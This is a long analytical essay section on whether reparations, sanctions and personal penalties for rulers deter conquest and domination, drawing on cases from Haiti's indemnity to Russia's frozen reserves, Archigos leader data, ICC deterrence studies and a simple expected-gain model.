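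Keeping land therefore seems to matter less to a family's recovery than whether the next generation can still go to school, find work and get help from relatives who have something left. Southern planters kept their land and recovered within a generation. Chinese landlords lost theirs, and their families still regained part of their position, though it took two generations. A new government can block all of these advantages for as long as it keeps trying, but China's stopped after about thirty years. Five cases with different wars, economies and governments are too few to show which of these advantages matters most.

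### Families missing from the records

All these studies cover only families whose descendants researchers could find. Ager and colleagues follow only men, because women usually changed their surnames when they married. A slaveholder whose only son died in the war has no son in the figures for 1900. The researchers checked that their results held without the men most likely to have fought, but this check still leaves out the families that died out. In China the problem is worse, because the surveys leave out landlords who died childless and families who fled to Taiwan or Hong Kong.

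Leaving out people who emigrated or died could bias the results in either direction. Several thousand white Southerners moved to Brazil, where slavery was legal until 1888, and several hundred thousand white South Africans have left since apartheid ended. People with money or professional qualifications could move more easily, and some have probably done better abroad than they would have at home, so leaving them out makes the old elite look poorer than it is. Leaving out the dead has the opposite effect, making the elite's recovery look more complete than it was.

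## Reparations and sanctions imposed on states

Former colonial powers have paid very little for slavery or colonial rule. The largest reparations agreed since 1950 came from Germany and Iraq, which had both lost wars. Sanctions take effect sooner than reparations claims made long after the harm, and can cost a country more, but governments have imposed heavy sanctions on only a few of the states that conquered or oppressed other people.

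### What states have paid

The table compares each sum with the payer's annual GDP at the time of the agreement, unless it gives another date. The percentages are approximate.

| Payment or offer | Amount | Share of one year's GDP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| West Germany to Israel and Jewish organisations (1952) | DM 3.45 billion over about 12 years | 2.5% |
| Germany for Nazi persecution, total since the early 1950s | Over €80 billion | 2% (of 2024 GDP) |
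| Britain to Kenyan victims of the Mau Mau repression (2013) | £19.9 million | 0.001% |
| Netherlands to Indonesian families (since 2011) | €20,000 per widow, €5,000 per child | Probably under 0.001% |
| Germany's offer to Namibia (2021) | €1.1 billion over 30 years | 0.03% |

The total Germany has paid for Nazi persecution understates the burden, because it paid much of the money when prices were lower and its economy was smaller. Even so, the payments were probably below 1 per cent of GDP in any single year.

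West Germany agreed to pay reparations to Israel, a state that did not exist until 1948 and so had not defeated it in the war. Konrad Adenauer, the chancellor, believed that Germany owed the money and also wanted the western powers to accept his country again. In a 1952 poll only 11 per cent of West Germans fully supported the agreement, and Adenauer needed opposition votes to get it through parliament. East Germany, which had lost the same war, refused to pay Israel anything, and its patron, the Soviet Union, did not press it to pay.

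Britain paid about £3,800 each, including legal costs, to 5,228 Kenyans whom colonial officials had tortured or mistreated in the 1950s while suppressing the Mau Mau uprising. The High Court in London had allowed a test case to go ahead, partly because Britain's own files documented the period thoroughly, and the government then settled. It expressed regret but denied legal liability. In 2018 the court dismissed a second case, with some 40,000 claimants, largely because too much time had passed.

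The Dutch payments also began with a lawsuit. In 2011 a court in The Hague held the state liable to the widows of men whom Dutch soldiers had executed in the village of Rawagede in 1947. The government later offered widows from other places the same sum as the Rawagede widows, and offered children €5,000 each. Even a thousand payments to children would total only €5 million, far less than the debt the Netherlands imposed on Indonesia in 1949.

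Germany offered Namibia money over the killing of tens of thousands of Herero and Nama people between 1904 and 1908. It called the killings a genocide "from today's perspective" but insisted that the money was development aid and not legal compensation. Many Herero and Nama leaders rejected the offer because the two governments had negotiated it without them, and four years later the governments had still not signed the final declaration. Germany's defeat in 1918 had not helped the victims, because the victors gave the colony to South Africa, which ruled it until 1990.

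### Haiti's payments to its former masters

Haiti paid far more, relative to its economy, than any country in the table, and the money went to its former slaveholders. The people enslaved in Saint-Domingue had defeated the French army and declared independence in 1804. In 1825 King Charles X of France sent 14 warships with an offer to recognise the new state if it paid 150 million francs to the former colonists and halved its customs duties for French ships. President Jean-Pierre Boyer agreed.

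The economist Thomas Piketty estimates that the indemnity equalled about three years of Haiti's national income, but only 2 per cent of France's. The first instalment was about six times the Haitian government's yearly revenue, so Haiti had to borrow from French bankers to pay it and then owed interest on the loan as well as the indemnity. France reduced the total to 90 million francs in 1838.

*The Ransom* (*New York Times*, 2022) used archival records to calculate that Haitians had paid 112 million francs over 64 years, or about $560 million in today's money. If the money had stayed in Haiti and grown as the Haitian economy did, it would have added $21 billion to the economy over time. On the more speculative assumption that Haiti would otherwise have grown as fast as its Latin American neighbours, the loss comes to $115 billion.

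In 2003 President Jean-Bertrand Aristide demanded that France repay Haiti $21.7 billion. Rebels drove him from office the following year, while France and the United States urged him to leave, and the interim government dropped the claim. In 2025 President Emmanuel Macron set up a commission of French and Haitian historians to study the indemnity, but promised no money.

### How claims for slavery reach trillions

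The sums claimed for slavery are far larger than anything a state has paid for it. In 2023 the Brattle Group, an economic consultancy, estimated that the countries responsible for transatlantic slavery owed between $100 trillion and $131 trillion. The estimate for Britain was £18.8 trillion, about seven times its annual GDP and nearly a million times what it had paid the Kenyans.

Most estimates of reparations for slavery start from what the victims lost. The simplest multiply the hours that enslaved people worked by the wages of free workers, then add interest. Using this method for the United States between 1776 and 1865, the political scientist Thomas Craemer got between $5.9 trillion and $14.2 trillion, depending on the hours he counted. The Brattle Group also put a price on early death, lost liberty, injury, mental suffering and sexual violence. No market sets a price on these harms,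 so the value chosen for a year of lost liberty can change the total by trillions.

The interest rate matters just as much. If a planter withheld £1 million of wages in 1800, the debt in 2026 would be about £88 million at 2 per cent annual compound interest, about £800 million at 3 per cent and over £61 billion at 5 per cent. The economist Utsa Patnaik used 5 per cent to calculate that Britain had drained about $45 trillion from India. A lower rate applied to the same trade records would give a small fraction of that total.

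A good argument for charging interest is that a state could otherwise shrink its debt by delaying payment. But enslaved people would have spent most of their wages on food and housing, as free workers did, so compounding the whole amount for two centuries assumes far more saving than was likely.

William Darity and Kirsten Mullen estimate the cost of closing the present gap in average wealth between Black and white Americans, which requires no compounding. They put it at about $14 trillion, or roughly two-thirds of US GDP at the time. This gap is easier to measure, but it also reflects a century and a half of discrimination after slavery.

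A claim based instead on what the exploiters gained would be much smaller, since Heblich and colleagues estimate that slavery added only a few per cent to Britain's national income. Slaveholders destroyed far more than they gained. A state that expected to pay for all the harm would therefore rarely find domination profitable, but no slave-trading government of the eighteenth century had reason to expect that.

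### The demands in late 2026

Campaigners for slavery reparations have made more diplomatic progress in 2026 than in most earlier years. On 25 March the UN General Assembly adopted the *Declaration of the Trafficking of Enslaved Africans and Racialized Chattel Enslavement* (2026) by 123 votes to 3, with 52 abstentions. It describes the enslavement of Africans as the gravest crime against humanity, calls on states to hold good-faith talks on apology and compensation, and notes that no comprehensive scheme of reparations yet exists. allAfrica's *Present but Displaced* (2026) lists Argentina, Israel and the United States as the three opponents, and Britain and the EU's members among those abstaining. Most of the countries that would have to pay therefore did not support the resolution, which is not legally binding.

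In August the UN committee that monitors the treaty against racial discrimination concluded that the treaty already obliges states to provide reparations for their part in the slave trade, according to allAfrica's *UN Committee Presents Legal Case for Broad Slavery Reparations* (2026). The committee interprets the treaty but cannot make a state pay.

The African Union made reparations its theme for 2025 and has since declared a decade of action on them. In June its reparations bodies met those of CARICOM, the organisation of Caribbean states, for the first time. The Irish Times' *Push for slave-trade reparations* (2026) reports that a conference in Ghana that month called for apologies, compensation, debt relief and the return of looted artefacts. But it is unclear who would negotiate for whom. The Institute for Security Studies' *Can the AU's Reparations Agenda Speak for All Afro-Descendants?*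 (2026) describes doubts among descendants of enslaved people in the United States and Europe about whether African governments may bargain on their behalf.

Britain softened its position slightly in November, when it agreed at a Commonwealth summit in Antigua and Barbuda to "time-bound" talks about the harms of the slave trade, according to New Vision's *UK to hold talks on harms of slave trade* (2026), though the leaders set no timetable. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, was open to an apology, which could come when Britain hosts the G20 summit in 2027, but ruled out paying reparations. He also suggested a "debt reset" for the poorest Commonwealth countries, which might change the interest they pay, Euronews' *Slavery reparations 'not feasible' for UK, foreign minister says* (2026) reports. So far this is only a suggestion, though it could be worth significant sums to those countries.

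Burnham's government argues that people in Britain today are not responsible for slavery. Philip Pierre, the prime minister of Saint Lucia and chair of CARICOM, answered that reparations concern the responsibility of states and institutions, which does not end with a generation. Ignite News' *CARICOM rejects UK position on reparations* (2026) also reports that Pierre pointed out that Britain compensated the slaveholders at the time. CARICOM wants the talks to cover its whole ten-point plan, including debt cancellation and monetary compensation.

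Pierre's argument may well be right about what Britain owes, but it doesn't make the prospect of reparations a better deterrent. Everybody who chose to trade in slaves is dead, and today's taxpayers would pay.

Caribbean governments are also considering legal ways to get Britain to negotiate, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Caribbean nations call for reparations from UK for transatlantic slave trade*. One obstacle is that Britain has not accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes with other Commonwealth countries. The court could still give an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly asked for one, but Britain would not have to follow it.

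### Conquest since 1945

A penalty imposed at the time of a conquest is more likely to reach the people who ordered the conquest than a later one. For most of history, international law imposed no such penalty on successful conquerors, because victory gave them a legal right to the territory. The UN Charter of 1945 prohibited the use of force against another state's territory. Governments now usually refuse to recognise an annexation, which can make it harder for the conqueror to attract investors or sell what the territory produces.

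Conquest became less successful after 1945. The political scientist Mark Zacher found in 2001 that about 80 per cent of wars over territory before that year had ended with land changing hands, but only about 30 per cent of those since. Zacher credited a norm, or shared expectation, that states will leave existing borders alone. Nuclear weapons, American alliances and the falling economic value of land are also plausible causes, since they all emerged or grew more important in the same decades.

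Dan Altman, another political scientist, doubts that the norm is as strong as Zacher thought. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he used a fuller list of attempted conquests and found that attempts to take small pieces of countries had continued even as attempts to take whole countries became rare. Before 1945, aggressors often started a war and then occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a thinly populated or undefended place and gambled that the owner would not fight to get it back. China took the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam this way in 1974, after a short naval battle.

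Altman concludes that the danger of war, rather than respect for borders as such, is the main restraint on states. If other governments punished every conquest, small seizures should have declined too. Governments have responded unevenly to larger seizures. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, seven months after the invasion, but Indonesia held East Timor for 24 years, and Morocco still controls most of Western Sahara.

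### Sanctions on South Africa

The UN imposed a compulsory arms embargo on apartheid South Africa in 1977. Most oil producers also refused to supply the country, so it bought oil through middlemen at a premium. P. W. Botha, its president, later said that it had spent an extra 22 billion rand on oil between 1973 and 1984. That is about a fifth of the country's 1984 GDP, spread over eleven years.

Banks did more sudden damage to South Africa's economy than official sanctions did. In the summer of 1985, with townships in revolt, Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers, and other banks followed. The rand collapsed, and the government suspended repayment of about $14 billion of foreign debt. The banks were mostly protecting their money, although campaigners had also pressed them to leave. The United States, the European Community and the Commonwealth then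 restricted trade and investment. By standard estimates, these official sanctions directly cost South Africa less than 1 per cent of national output a year.

It is hard to say how much the sanctions did to end apartheid. The economist Philip Levy argued in 1999 that they played a small role compared with Black resistance, the inefficiency of apartheid itself and the collapse of the Soviet Union, which made the government less afraid of the African National Congress. But white voters did care about isolation. In 1992 nearly 69 per cent of them voted to continue negotiations, after the government warned that sanctions would return if they refused.

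Black workers also lost jobs because of the sanctions, and the new democratic government inherited the apartheid government's debts. It paid about 20,000 victims of apartheid-era abuses 30,000 rand each, from a budget that Black taxpayers helped fund. South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had suggested a wealth tax to help pay for reparations, but the government did not introduce one.

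### Sanctions on Russia

Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 to take the whole country, and the response was much stronger than after it seized Crimea in 2014. Western governments cut major Russian banks off from international payments, restricted technology exports to Russia and barred their shippers and insurers from handling Russian oil sold above a set price.

Russia's economy suffered less damage than expected. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund forecast that Russian output would fall by 8.5 per cent that year. It fell by a little over 1 per cent, then grew by more than 4 per cent in each of the next two years, before slowing to about 1 per cent in 2025. China and India bought the oil that Europe no longer wanted. The US Treasury estimated in late 2023 that the economy was over 5 per cent smaller than it would have been without the invasion, but this combines the effects of sanctions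 with those of the war. GDP also overstates how well a country at war is doing, because it counts the production of tanks as output. Russian households have faced high inflation and interest rates that reached 21 per cent.

The most unusual penalty was the freeze on the Russian central bank's reserves. About €260 billion is frozen, about €210 billion of it in the European Union, according to Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026). The total is about a sixth of Russia's GDP before the invasion. Most of it is at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments.

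As of November 2026 Russia still owns its frozen assets but cannot use them. In December 2025 the EU made the freeze indefinite, ending the need to renew it every six months. It had considered lending the money to Ukraine, to be repaid only if Russia paid reparations, but Belgium feared having to compensate Russia, and EU leaders instead borrowed €90 billion for Ukraine on the markets. The EU does use income from the assets to support Ukraine. Euroclear recently reported earning €3.6 billion on them, 6 per cent less than a year earlier, according to Moskva 24's *Euroclear получил 3,6 млрд евро от замороженных российских активов* (2026).

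Confiscation would carry risks for those who ordered it. Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026) summarises an interview in which Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, said that the Russian assets make up over 80 per cent of its balance sheet and that no amount of capital would let it survive a one-sided seizure. Belgian taxpayers might have to help, she said, because the state is a shareholder. Russia's central bank is fighting the freeze in court. Sputnik's *Russian Central Bank Challenges EU Regulation Blocking $230Bln Claim Against Euroclear* (2026) reports that in September the bank challenged an EU regulation that blocks its €200 billion claim. It has also asked a Belgian court to send a bailiff for Euroclear's documents, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents*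 (2026).

Private Russian investors have fared better than the state. Elvira Nabiullina, the central bank's governor, said in November that they had recovered most of their frozen assets, partly through substitute bonds.

The Russian government apparently did not expect the freeze, so it was no deterrent. In March 2022 Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said that nobody predicting Western sanctions could have imagined it. Knowing that it can happen may now make some other governments more cautious, but a government planning a conquest could move its reserves somewhere safer first.

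### Payments without defeat

These cases suggest that large payments follow military defeat or strong outside pressure, and that claims against undefeated powers yield little. Iraq fits this pattern best, since after it was defeated in 1991 the UN Security Council made it use oil revenue to pay for the damage from its invasion of Kuwait. By 2022 it had paid $52.4 billion, about a quarter of its GDP at the time.

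Switzerland is a less clear case because it had not lost a war. In 1998 its two largest banks agreed to pay $1.25 billion to settle claims about the dormant accounts of Holocaust victims and other wartime dealings. The banks faced lawsuits in the United States, where states and cities were also threatening to stop doing business with them. Two years later, Germany's government and companies agreed to a DM 10 billion fund for former forced labourers under similar pressure.

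The clearest counterexamples are payments to a state's own citizens. In 1988 the United States agreed to pay $20,000 to each surviving Japanese American it had interned during the Second World War, about $1.6 billion in total. New Zealand has transferred more than NZ$2 billion in money and land to Māori groups whose land the Crown took in the nineteenth century. In 2023 a Canadian court approved a settlement of C$23.3 billion, about 0.8 per cent of GDP, for First Nations children and families the government had harmed by underfunding child services. No foreign army or sanction compelled these payments. However, much of the Canadian harm was recent, and the claimants in all three countries could vote and use the courts, which colonial subjects usually could not do.

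In 2008 Italy promised Libya $5 billion over 20 years in compensation for colonial rule. The total was about 0.2 per cent of Italy's annual GDP, and Italy funded it with a tax surcharge that fell mainly on the oil company Eni. In return, Italy expected Libya to stop migrants' boats and favour Italian firms. Italy suspended the treaty in 2011, as Libya's government was collapsing, and most of the money had not been paid.

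Former colonial powers also give foreign aid, but aid is a poor substitute for a debt because a donor can cut it whenever it likes. Britain spent over £11 billion on foreign aid in 2013, more than 500 times what it paid the Kenyans that year. Much of this went to countries that Britain had never ruled, and Britain has since cut its aid budget sharply.

Whether a state pays reparations depends less on whether it was defeated than on whether the claimants, or someone acting for them, have leverage over it. Kuwait had the backing of the Security Council, which controlled Iraq's oil exports. Holocaust survivors could sue in American courts, and Ukraine's allies happened to hold Russian reserves. The Caribbean states have a strong moral case and a large majority in the General Assembly, but they do not yet have the leverage to make Britain pay.

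Even effective enforcement does not ensure that the people responsible pay. Saddam Hussein ordered the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, but Iraq paid most of the compensation after he lost power in 2003. When it made the last payment in 2022, most Iraqis had been born after the invasion.

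## What happened to the rulers themselves

Japan recovered from the Second World War, but in 1948 the Allies hanged Tojo Hideki, the prime minister who had taken the country to war with the United States. A ruler's fate can therefore differ from the country's, so penalties on rulers need separate evidence. These penalties also bear directly on premise 3, because they fall on someone who made the decision.

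### How leaders fare after losing office

The most useful data come from Archigos, a database of the people who effectively ruled each independent state between 1875 and 2004. In *Introducing Archigos*, Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza recorded how each leader lost power and what happened to them over the following year.

| How the leader lost office | Cases | No penalty (%) | Exile (%) | Prison (%) | Death (%) |
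| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By the normal rules, such as an election or retirement | 1,893 | 93 | 5 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Irregularly, mostly through coups, revolts and assassinations | 567 | 19 | 43 | 18 | 20 |
| Removal by another state | 72 | 22 | 54 | 22 | 1 |
| All cases | 2,573 | 75 | 15 | 6 | 5 |

The last row also includes 41 leaders whose health ended their time in office. Three-quarters of all leaders suffered no penalty, compared with only about a fifth of those whose opponents forced them out.

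It is unclear whether exile should count as a penalty. Idi Amin, whose government killed a great many Ugandans, spent his exile in a villa in Saudi Arabia, and Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa point out in *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (2022) that exile need not end in disaster. If we count only prison and death, 2 per cent of leaders suffered a penalty after a regular exit and 38 per cent after an irregular one.

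The one-year limit makes it more likely that a penalty reflects what the leader did in office, but it misses punishments that come later. Tojo, for example, would count as unpunished because he resigned in July 1944, more than a year before his arrest.

These figures also give little evidence of why a leader suffered. People who seize power have a reason to jail, exile or kill the previous ruler, however mild his rule, because he might try to come back. In Haiti, 64 per cent of former leaders suffered a penalty. None of the eight presidents who lost power there between December 1908 and July 1915 ruled an empire, but all ended up in exile, in prison or dead, and a mob tore the last to pieces.

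### Regime type and defeat

*Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) used data on 2,130 leaders between 1919 and 2003 to estimate their risk of irregular removal. Over five years, a leader who had come to power lawfully and stayed at peace faced a risk of about 5 per cent in a parliamentary democracy, 14 per cent in an autocracy and 23 per cent in a mixed regime, which combines features of both. Leaders of parliamentary democracies were very likely to lose office within those five years, but nearly always by the normal rules, and so without further penalty.

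Rulers who lost a war fared much worse. For the leader of a mixed regime who had come to power irregularly, for instance in a coup, the five-year risk of irregular removal was about 33 per cent if he stayed at peace and 62 per cent if he started a war and lost it. About 80 per cent of leaders who lost office irregularly went on to suffer exile, prison or death. The chance of irregular removal followed by one of these penalties therefore rose from about 26 per cent (0.33 × 0.8) to about 50 per cent (0.62 × 0.8). Leaders choose whether to start wars, so part of this difference may reflect the kind of leader who takes that risk.

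A one-in-two chance of exile, prison or death is a serious deterrent for anyone who expects to lose. But that is a penalty for failed conquest, and the argument for restraint depends on a penalty that follows success. Goemans found no sign of one, as victory in war did not clearly raise or lower the risk of irregular removal.

Starting a conflict was associated with a lower risk of a coup. Goemans suggests that a ruler can use a war to keep dangerous officers busy at the front. Amin sent his army into Tanzania in 1978 largely to deal with a mutiny in his own forces, but Tanzania then invaded Uganda and drove him out. A ruler who already expects to die in a coup has little to lose by attacking a neighbour, so harsh personal penalties can encourage aggression. Debs and Goemans similarly argue in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* that leaders make peace more readily when losing office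 is less dangerous.

### Hastings, Leopold and other colonial rulers

Archigos covers only independent states, so it leaves out the governors and commanders who ran colonies. No comparable data exist for them, so we have to rely on individual cases.

Warren Hastings governed Bengal for the East India Company from 1772 to 1785. The House of Commons impeached him in 1787, after his return to England, on charges that included extorting money from Indian rulers. The House of Lords tried him from 1788 to 1795 and acquitted him. His defence cost about £70,000, most of his fortune, but the Company gave him a pension of £4,000 a year and a large loan. He lived on his country estate until he died at 85. The trial was an ordeal, and later governors may have taken some warning from it, but few imperial governments even put their governors on trial.

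Leopold II, the king of the Belgians, ruled the Congo as his personal possession from 1885. His agents took hostages, burned villages and killed people to make the population gather rubber. Historians disagree about how many died, but many put the number in the millions. An international campaign against these abuses led Belgium to take the colony from him in 1908, on generous terms. Belgium took over the Congo's debts, set aside about 45 million francs to finish Leopold's building projects, and promised him another 50 million in gratitude for his sacrifices. He died the following year, still king and extremely rich, but with his reputation ruined.

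Lesser officials also did well. In 1865 Edward Eyre, the governor of Jamaica, put down a rebellion by having troops kill more than 400 people. The British government dismissed him, but English courts refused to put him on trial and he later received a pension. Lothar von Trotha, who commanded the German campaign to destroy the Herero, received one of Prussia's highest military honours on his return. In 1962 France granted its soldiers an amnesty for what they had done in Algeria. A governor could lose his career over his conduct in a colony, but I know of no case in which a colonial power executed one for how he treated its subjects.

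### Nuremberg and Tokyo

After the Second World War the victors put surviving leaders of Germany and Japan on trial, partly for starting aggressive wars. The Nuremberg tribunal tried 22 men, sentenced 12 of them to death and acquitted three. Ten were hanged, because Hermann Göring killed himself the night before and Martin Bormann, whom the court had tried in his absence, was already dead. The Tokyo tribunal convicted 25 men, seven of whom were executed. The other 18 received prison sentences, and all of them who survived were free by 1956.

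These trials are the clearest case of conquerors being personally punished for conquest, and they depended on the conquerors' total defeat. In 1919 the victors of the First World War wanted to try Wilhelm II, the former German emperor, but he was living in the Netherlands, which they had not occupied. The Dutch government refused to hand him over, and he died at his country house there in 1941.

Even after 1945, the victors did not prosecute people who were useful to them. The United States expected Emperor Hirohito to make Japan easier to govern, so it did not try him. He reigned until 1989. Kishi Nobusuke, a minister in Tojo's wartime cabinet, spent three years in prison without trial and became prime minister in 1957.

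The victors of the Second World War did not put themselves on trial. A Soviet judge sat at Nuremberg, although the Soviet Union had invaded Poland and Finland in 1939. France and the Netherlands sent judges to Tokyo while their armies were fighting to retake Indochina and Indonesia.

### Whether the prospect of trial deters

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which began work in 2002, was meant to make trials less dependent on who had won. It can try anyone, including a head of state, for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes. John Bolton, an American official who opposed the court, wrote in 2001 that a weak and distant court would not deter "hard men like Pol Pot".

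Jo and Simmons (2016), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, tested this with data on 101 countries that had had a civil war since 1945. They counted the civilians whom government forces and rebel groups deliberately killed each year from 1989 to 2011. They compared countries that had joined the court with those that had not, allowing for differences such as the type of regime and whether a civil war was under way.

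Jo and Simmons's estimates imply that a government belonging to the International Criminal Court would have killed about 53 civilians where a non-member would have killed 100. Governments also killed fewer civilians when the court's prosecutor was more active worldwide and when their countries had written the crimes it prosecutes into national law. Membership reduced killings more in countries that received more foreign aid or had a growing number of human rights groups. Jo and Simmons infer that leaders feared losing money and support as well as going to prison.

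The results for rebels were weaker. Jo and Simmons (2017) corrected a coding error in the rebel data, and in the corrected version rebels killed about 70 per cent more civilians in member countries than elsewhere. The results for governments did not change.

Selection is the main difficulty, because governments choose whether to join. A government that is already becoming less violent has less to fear from the court, so it may be more likely to join and would have killed fewer people anyway. Jo and Simmons matched members with similar non-members and still found an effect, but they acknowledge that matching cannot remove unmeasured differences. Another weakness is that their measure of the prosecutor's activity is the same for every country in a given year, which makes its effect hard to separate from other global changes.

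*International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (Dancy 2024) surveys other research, which has produced mixed results. One study of African civil wars found that the court may deter rebels but not governments, the reverse of what Jo and Simmons found. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, atrocities increased around the time the court convicted one rebel leader and declined around the time another surrendered to it. In Kenya, state killings fell after the court opened an investigation, but two of the suspects, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, campaigned against foreign interference and won the 2013 election.

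Dancy thinks powerful people do worry about the court. In 2002 the Afghan warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum gathered his ninety commanders to warn them that it might prosecute them. Dancy's statistical analysis found less mass violence over time in countries whose nationals had received more and longer sentences from international courts. But he thinks this is mostly because the sentences change people's sense of what is acceptable, and only partly because of fear. If he is right, trials do some good, but they give little support to an argument based on rulers' self-interest.

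### Closing off exile

A threat of trial can also backfire. A ruler who is losing a civil war may want to give up, but his opponents can break any promise of safety once he has disbanded his army. Exile used to solve this problem by putting him out of their reach. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera.

Exile became riskier in 1998, when governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court (ICC) and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator, in London. *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric 2018) compared leaders who had presided over mass atrocities with leaders who had not. Before 1998, the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Since then, leaders who presided over atrocities have been about six times less likely to go into exile.

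In his earlier dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric (2015) found that after 1998, but not before, civil wars lasted significantly longer when a guilty leader was in power. He also found that leaders had become about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities, and argued that they wanted to keep exile available. If so, the threat of prosecution would save lives by deterring atrocities, but lead to more deaths once a leader had committed them, because the war would last longer.

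The finding on exile is more convincing than the one on the fall in atrocities, because innocent leaders from the same years provide a comparison. The finding on atrocities compares one period with another, and much else changed after the Cold War.

Individual cases only partly fit the theory. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003, but Nigeria gave him up three years later and an international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison. In 2011 Muammar Gaddafi of Libya turned down offers of sanctuary and fought until rebels killed him. Bashar al-Assad of Syria, Krcmaric's third example from that period, fought for more than 13 years, as the theory would predict, but fled to Russia in December 2024. His escape shows that a guilty ruler can still find a safe home if a powerful state will protect him.

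Safe exile has drawbacks too. *I'll Be Back?*, a study of exiled leaders, presents evidence that they can stir up conflict in the countries they left.

### The court and powerful states

The United States, China, Russia, India and Israel have never joined the International Criminal Court. The court can try their citizens for crimes committed in a member country, but it has no police and relies on governments to make arrests. It issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin, Russia's president, in 2023 and one for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, in 2024. Putin then visited Mongolia and Netanyahu visited Hungary, both members at the time, and neither country made an arrest. At the start of 2026, the court's prosecutor and several of its judges were under American sanctions.

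Everyone the International Criminal Court had convicted of atrocities by then came from a rebel group or a militia. Its most prominent prisoner was Rodrigo Duterte, the former president of the Philippines, whom it accuses of crimes against humanity over killings in his war on drugs. Philippine police arrested him in March 2025, nearly three years after he left office, and after his family had fallen out with his successor.

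The court has even less power to prosecute conquest itself. It can try people for the crime of aggression, but not when the accused is a citizen of a state that has not joined the court. The charge against Putin therefore concerns the deportation of Ukrainian children, not the invasion.

### Losing power and doing harm

A ruler's personal risk depends more on whether he loses power than on how serious his crimes were. Saddam Hussein stayed in office for 12 years after his defeat in Kuwait, until an American-led invasion removed him. Iraq hanged him in 2006 for the killing of 148 people from the town of Dujail, while a second trial, over the deaths of tens of thousands of Kurds, was still going on.

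Leopoldo Galtieri, the Argentine dictator who invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, lost office within days of losing the war. Argentine judges acquitted him in 1985 of charges arising from the military government's campaign of murder and torture. A military court then sentenced him to 12 years in prison for mishandling the war.

The seriousness of a ruler's crimes matters more than it used to. Since 1998, fallen rulers who committed mass killings have had fewer places to take refuge than those who did not. But this mainly affects rulers who have fallen or expect to. In 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe agreed to set up a special tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine. It could in principle try Putin for the invasion, but only after he leaves office.

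## How a possible penalty affects the decision to dominate

A tribunal that can try a ruler only after he leaves office might still restrain him, if he thinks about it before he acts. So might the prospect of reparations, sanctions or a ruined economy. How much these prospects restrain him depends on what he stands to gain, how likely he is to succeed and what he would lose if he failed. A simple model helps to compare these factors.

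### A model of the decision

Suppose that a ruler is deciding whether to try to dominate another people or deal with them peacefully. Peaceful dealing counts as zero, and every other value is a gain or loss compared with it. His attempt succeeds with probability *p* and brings him a gain *B*, or it fails and costs him *F*. If it succeeds, there is a probability *q* that a penalty *L* follows later. He bears a share *s* of that penalty, and because it comes late he counts it at only a fraction *d* of its size. His expected gain is

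p(B − q·s·d·L) − (1 − p)F.

If he cares only about his own interests, he makes the attempt whenever this is above zero.

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates from history. Let the gain be 100, the cost of failure 80 and the chance of success 0.5. The later penalty is 60, with a one-in-five chance of happening, and a tenth of it falls on the ruler. It arrives after 50 years, and he discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, so *d* is 1/1.03⁵⁰, or about 0.23. The penalty then lowers the value of success by 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.23 × 60, or about 0.27, and the expected gain is

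0.5 × (100 − 0.27) − 0.5 × 80 ≈ 9.9.

With no later penalty, the expected gain would be 10. A penalty more than half as large as the prize reduces it by only about 0.14.

| Change to the example | Expected gain |
| --- | --- |
| None | 9.9 |
| No later penalty | 10.0 |
| Penalty is certain | 9.3 |
| Penalty is immediate | 9.4 |
| Ruler bears all of it | 8.6 |
| Penalty is certain and immediate, but he bears a tenth | 7.0 |
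| Penalty is immediate and he bears all of it, but it is only 20% likely | 4.0 |
| Penalty is certain and he bears all of it, but after 50 years | 3.2 |
| Penalty is certain, immediate and all his | −20.0 |
| Chance of success falls to 0.4 | −8.1 |

The penalty has so little effect because the model multiplies three fractions together. To deter this ruler, the product *q·s·d* would have to exceed one third, but in the example it is less than 0.5 per cent. Raising the penalty is a poor substitute because it would have to reach about 4,400, or 44 times the prize.

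Each percentage point in his chance of success changes his expected gain by about 1.8, which is 13 times the effect of the whole later penalty. He makes the attempt if he thinks his chance is above 44.5 per cent, compared with 44.4 per cent if there were no later penalty. If the penalty were certain, immediate and fell entirely on him, the threshold would be 67 per cent.

The result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the ruler is not close to indifferent about whether to dominate. If his loss from failure were 100 instead of 80, his expected gain without the later penalty would be exactly zero, and even a tiny penalty would make it negative. The second is that he receives the whole gain of 100 but bears only a tenth of the later penalty. If he received a tenth of every gain and loss, his share would not affect the decision, because it would shrink every term equally.

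### Certainty, severity and delay

In the model, doubling the probability of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. Durlauf and Nagin, who study criminal punishment, compare the two by varying the chance of being caught and the length of the sentence while keeping their product, the expected sentence, constant. If people responded only to the expected sentence, these changes would make no difference to them.

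Nagin's review *Deterrence* (2017) concludes that the chance of being caught deters crime much more than the severity of the punishment. Offenders in Florida face the harsher penalties of the adult courts from their eighteenth birthday, but one careful study found no clear drop in offending at that age. Long federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, also had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious conviction could mean 25 years or more in prison, was more effective. Arrest rates were about 20 per cent lower among people with two strikes than among similar people with one, although the imprisonment probably cost far more than the prevented crime was worth.

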